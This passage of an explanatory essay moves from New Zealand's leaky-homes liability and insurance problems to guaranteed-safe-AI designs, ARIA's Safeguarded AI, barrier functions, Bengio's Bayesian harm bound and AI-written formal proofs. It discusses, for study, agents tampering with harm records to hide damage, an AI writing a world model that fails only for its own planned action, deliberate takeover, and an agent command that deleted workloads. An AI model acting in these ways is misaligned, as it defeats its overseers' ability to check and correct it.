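Another approach is to wait for the harm and then make whoever caused it pay, which works only if that party still exists. Hunn and colleagues found that lawsuits put most of the responsibility on the building inspector, although many others had contributed. New Zealand law can make each party at fault liable for the whole loss. If a court found a council 20% responsible for $269,000 of damage and the developer's company had dissolved, the council and its ratepayers could owe the full amount. The law also barred claims made more than ten years after the building work, so an owner who found rot in the eleventh year had to pay for the repairs, even though the frame was supposed to last 50 years. A longer period for claims would help only if the defendant could still pay (the judgment-proof problem).

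Insurance can still pay for repairs after a builder has gone out of business, but New Zealand's insurers covered sudden events, such as a burst pipe, and excluded gradual rot. Covering rot would also have been difficult to price. PricewaterhouseCoopers' estimate of 42,000 affected homes was about one in eight of those built in the period. To break even on the $11.3 billion bill, insurers would have had to charge about $34,000 for every home built. Based on the inquiry's highest estimate in 2002, the break-even premium would have been about $725. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes part of the failure to treating uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, as ordinary risk. Defects in a popular product also produce claims from thousands of homes at about the same time, which is hard for an insurer to survive. British Columbia's home warranty scheme for builders,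 for example, collapsed.

North Carolina required manufacturers of one type of cladding to give a 20-year warranty. A manufacturer is more likely than a small builder to still be in business 20 years later, and the warranty gives it a reason to test the product before selling it. But cladding warranties usually depend on annual inspection and maintenance, and Hunn and colleagues found that most owners didn't know this.

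With a bond, the builder hands over money in advance and gets it back if nothing goes wrong, so the money is available even if the company fails. The bond has to be large enough to cover the loss and last until the damage appears. A parliamentary committee in New South Wales proposed that buyers hold back the last 5% of the price until officials certified the home as fit to occupy. On a typical New Zealand home, which cost about $138,000 to build, that would be $6,900, and the builder would collect it before the rot began. A $34,000 bond held for 15 years would have covered the average loss. At a 5% annual cost of capital, it would also have added $1,700 a year to the cost of every home, including the sound ones.

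### Releasing a new method gradually

The most direct way to learn about late harm is to try a new method on a small scale and wait. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Mumford suggests treating regulatory regimes as experiments, and asks whether this would have revealed the weaknesses in the 1991 system early.

Suppose the regulator had allowed a new cladding on only 100 homes and opened the walls of 20 of them after two years. If one home in eight had visible rot by then, inspectors would have had about a 7% chance of finding none. Even if all 100 homes had needed repairs at $269,000 each, the total would have been about $27 million.

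The trial would work less well for slower damage. If only 2% of the homes had visible rot after two years, a sample of 20 would have a 67% chance of including none of them, and the regulator would probably approve the cladding. Builders who know that somebody will open the walls may also take more care than usual. A ten-year trial would catch more defects, but it would also keep a good cladding off the market for ten years.

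## Checking predicted outcomes before the agent acts

A ten-year trial of a new wall is safe but slow. Software can instead predict an action's outcome and block the action if the prediction crosses the limit. A world model, a formal description of how actions change the world, can make this prediction from the proposed action alone, whereas a proxy such as the surrogate index needs early results, which exist only after somebody has acted.

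### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally, this evidence is a proof that other software can check.

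Suppose the procurement agent proposes in March to sign its three-year lease.

1. The world model reads the contract and the company's accounts. It forecasts payments of zero for March, April and May, then $9,000 a month for 33 months.
2. The specification requires total payments to stay at or below $5,000 in every month of the next three years, with a probability of at least 99%.
3. The verifier finds that June's payment breaks the specification in every future the world model allows, so it refuses the signature.

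The forecast removes the effect lag, because the refusal comes before the company owes anything.

The verifier can block a harm only if the world model predicts it and the specification forbids it. Suppose the agent proposes to cancel the backup contract. The model may correctly predict a high risk of data loss, but the verifier will approve the cancellation if the specification mentions only dollars. If the agent instead proposes to buy disks with an undiscovered defect, the model will predict that the disks last, so the verifier will approve the purchase even if the specification forbids data loss.

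Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few narrow properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
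| Verifier | No guarantee | Automated attempts to make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read |

They also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. An agent that has done so gains nothing by going further, unlike the agents in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Any proof is relative to the world model, and the guarantee weakens as the forecast gets longer. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

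(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per day and an ε of 0.1%, the proof guarantees a probability of at least 97% for a month but only 33% for the three years of the lease. The true probability may be much higher.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach and first directed by Dalrymple. In an early funding call, ARIA described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI built to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on safety guarantees for particular applications.

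The programme has since cancelled a funding round for specialised machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the round's £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the nine original projects could finish.

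In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme's latest funding is £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their subjects include containing AI agents and the code on Android devices.

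None of these reasons implies that world models of physical systems don't work. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly and governments weren't. But the new projects will provide little evidence about harder cases, such as an economy or a river, because they mostly concern software and hardware, which people can describe far more completely.

### Recoverable states

Forecasting only the next step isn't enough, because an agent can be within every limit and already unable to avoid a breach. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs

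v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If there is a wall 100 metres ahead, the driver has to brake by the 60-metre mark. At 70 metres the car hasn't hit anything, but nothing the driver does with the brakes will prevent the crash.

A state is recoverable if some course of action from there keeps every variable within its limit. Control engineers call the set of all such states the viability kernel. A limit on outcomes is safe to enforce only if it keeps the agent inside this set, so the 100-metre limit in practice takes effect at 60 metres.

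One way to enforce this is a barrier function, which Ammann includes among the kinds of proof the programme wants to support. It gives each state a number that is zero or higher only if the state is recoverable. For the car, with x as the distance travelled, the function is

h = 100 − x − v² / (2a).

Full braking keeps h constant, so a car that starts braking while h is zero or higher will stop in time. An engineer proves this once, so while the car is moving, software only has to check that the next action won't make h negative.

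The same reasoning applies to money. If the company can end the lease before June for a $4,000 fee, signing is recoverable, because the agent can still end it in May. If the fee is $6,000, the company will break its $5,000 limit whether it stays or leaves, so the verifier must refuse to let the agent sign. With a 25-hour delay, the DN42 agent overshot by $6,800 before it could be stopped, so under a $500 limit no state was recoverable once it was spending at its average rate.

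When effects lag, an activity has to stop well before its measured damage reaches the limit. Suppose a factory causes 100 units of damage a month, the damage reaches the river a year later, and the river can absorb 1,500 units. When the factory stops, another 1,200 units are still on the way, so it has to stop by the time 300 units have reached the river.

These calculations depend on the model being right. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A driver who brakes at the 60-metre mark will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres an hour. A cautious engineer could assume the weaker brakes and require braking at the 50-metre mark. Assuming brakes half as strong as the original ones would mean braking at the 20-metre mark, and if the engineer always assumes the worst case, the car may hardly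 move.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should monitor whether its model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't. Ammann describes the same arrangement for industrial control. It allows the main controller to be an AI that nobody fully understands, as long as the monitor hands control to the backup while recovery is still possible. The arrangement requires a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an agent that has revealed a customer's medical history to a supplier can't take it back, so the check has to happen before the agent sends the message.

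### A bound on the probability of harm

An engineer who doesn't know how good the brakes are could consider several theories at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper compares the method to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence. If one member is right, even if nobody knows which, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability.

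Some theories deserve more weight than others. In Bayesian statistics, a theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After data D arrive, its new (posterior) probability is proportional to

P(τ) × P(D | τ),

where P(D | τ) is how likely the theory made those data. Suppose the agent wants to buy more of some cheap disks that the company has tried for a month, and the company accepts at most a 10% chance of losing data.

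| Theory about the disks | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of data loss |
|---|---|---|
| All are sound | 81% | 1% |
| Some are defective | 15% | 30% |
| The whole batch is defective | 4% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of data loss is 8.9%, so a rule based on averages approves the purchase, even though the chance is 30% if some disks are defective.

Bengio and colleagues' rule uses the most pessimistic of the plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α at 0.1, the rule keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 30%. With α at 0.03, it keeps all three and gives a bound of 90%, and it blocks the purchase in both cases.

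Their theorem says that if

α < δ × P(τ*),

where τ* is the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, for any action at any time. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the company accepts a 5% chance that the bound will fail, α has to be below 0.005. The theorem doesn't require the observations to be independent of one another, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next.

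The main difficulty is that the rule can be too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated game with ten slot machines, where the agent earned rewards but the machine exploded if a reward was too high. When α was close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a rule based on averages. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would have required an α below 0.00005, which would have made the rule very cautious.

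The game also showed a problem with limiting risk one action at a time. Each round lasted up to 25 actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in a full round is 93%. A company that approves any action with less than a 10% risk ignores the total risk, just as a company that approves any number of refunds under $500 ignores the total refunded.

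### When the true theory is missing

The bound holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the data, which may still be far from the truth about harm.

Suppose every theory about the disks assumes that they fail independently, but a software fault will destroy all of them after 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. The disks work perfectly for three years, and each month of good data raises the probability that they are sound, until the estimated chance of data loss is close to 1%. The estimated risk is lowest just before the disks fail. Changing α doesn't help, because it only determines which of the included theories are kept. A regulator whose theories all assumed treated timber would have made the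 same mistake about New Zealand's walls.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory is that the record shows harm when harm occurs, and another is that it shows whatever was written in it. Both predict the same data until someone tampers, so no amount of evidence from before then can separate them. A small enough α will probably keep both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering itself as a harm, the rule can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. This is an advantage over learning from recorded losses, which would treat a successful cover-up as a safe result.

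Calculating exact posteriors over realistic theories takes too much computing power, so a working system would probably estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors, including what to do if the agent learns to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Supporters of world models argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people see and question them. An auditor who reads "the frame is treated timber" can ask what happens if it isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a model can be incomplete as long as it is detailed enough for its specification, and that it can be designed to overstate dangers it describes poorly.

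Critics reply that nobody can model the effects people most want to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, doubting that engineers can write accurate models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research goals, but says they "remain challenging to construct".

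For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of possible responses without predicting which one will occur, and that the verifier should check them all. This works well for limits the agent can keep however people respond. If the procurement agent asks a supplier for a discount, the supplier may agree, refuse or raise its prices, but the agent can stay within its budget in every case because it doesn't have to buy. The method can't guarantee limits on the responses themselves, such as that the supplier won't feel deceived and end the relationship. If the set includes that response, the verifier has to refuse the message. If the set leaves it out, the proof gives little assurance that it won't happen.

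Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require sufficiently accurate models to be possible. This is reasonable for deliberate takeovers, but an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give its overseers a model they can read. An agent can also do serious damage it didn't predict, as the builders of New Zealand's leaky homes did.

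A world model that is usually accurate may still be wrong about the plan an agent chooses. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, prediction or control can each lead to an unsafe decision. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans, and its world model misclassifies ten dangerous ones as safe but gets the rest right. The model is 99% accurate, but if those ten plans are the cheapest because they leave out a safeguard, an agent trying to save money will choose one of them.

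*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler, checkable version of it, and measure how far the two differ. This could make large models easier to verify, but the comparison doesn't measure how far either model differs from parts of the world the agent has never encountered.

Despite these arguments, the approach still looks useful in many settings. Contracts, warehouses and power grids have known rules and instruments, and models of them can include a margin for error. The case is much weaker for an agent that negotiates, gives advice or designs molecules, because nobody can say how large the margin should be.

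### Proofs for 123 software libraries

For a long time, a practical objection to guaranteed safe AI was that proofs took too much work. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much this has changed. With its partner Theorem, the company had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

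The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, whereas the tests could only try some of those inputs. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process, and the proofs total about 180 million lines.

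A person working full time would need 24 years to read the proofs at one line a second, but nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model tries again. This is an unusually strong defence against an untrustworthy author, because a plausible but invalid argument from a capable AI can mislead a person but not the checker.

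The proofs are narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified ways into the libraries, on a modelled Linux system with a RISC-V processor, which has a relatively simple design. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof for a complete program on x86, a more common design that is notably harder to model. Even so, processors have manuals that specify what each instruction should do, and there is no equivalent for a river.

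A program can also do harm without crashing. The command that deleted about 200 workloads at Anthropic worked correctly on the empty filter it received, so a proof that the program couldn't crash wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Preventing it would have required someone to think of a specification such as "never delete a workload that isn't on the agent's list".

People who do formal verification report that the main difficulty is now describing the system and what to prove about it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs have become easier to produce, specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions have become the bottleneck. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says that Claude could produce proofs with little human involvement, but that writing the definitions behind them was harder. In Category Labs' *Finding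 bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers checking a blockchain warn that a proof about a model can miss faults if the real program differs from the model. All three groups sell or use verification, so they have a stake in it, but here they are describing a limit of their own method.

### Checking a model written by a more capable AI

If people can't write a world model of something complicated, they could ask an AI to do it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models to write much of the code. The proof checker would still catch false proofs, but no equivalent program can confirm that a world model is correct.

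Current successes in formal checking depend on having something independent to compare with, and no such reference exists for the world economy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. Software then matched the statement they had proved to one in Mathlib, an existing library of formal mathematics, which confirmed that it was the right statement. The match is less clear for ordinary programs. ScienceToStartup summarises a test in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of problems, while a stricter scoring method accepted 81.3%.

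Human experts could audit the model, but if it contains 10,000 assumptions and each takes five minutes to check, one person needs about five months. If the experts check a random 200, they have a 98% chance of missing a single false assumption. Omissions are even harder to find because there is nothing written down to check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether a learned model gives enough weight to theories from the scientific literature. That would reveal whether the AI has left out something people know, but not something only the AI has learned.

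The danger is greatest if the AI that writes the model also has to obey the limit, as when JPMorgan's traders relied on their own analyst's risk model. A more capable AI could write a model that has no visible problems and fails only for the action the AI plans to take. Companies should therefore have a second AI write the model and a third search for counterexamples, which are situations that the model predicts are safe but a person can see are not. A person can often judge a single counterexample without understanding the whole model. If the search finds none, the model may be sound, or the searching AI may share the blind spots or interests of the AI that wrote the model.

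Ammann recognises that trust now rests on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases. The aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. How much help people can safely take from AI is listed as an open question in Ammann's thesis, since it depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are.

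The programme also plans to compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs, so that people learn when the two disagree. This would catch a wrong assumption about brakes the first time the car slowed down, but not the fault in the disks, because every observation would agree with the model for more than three years.
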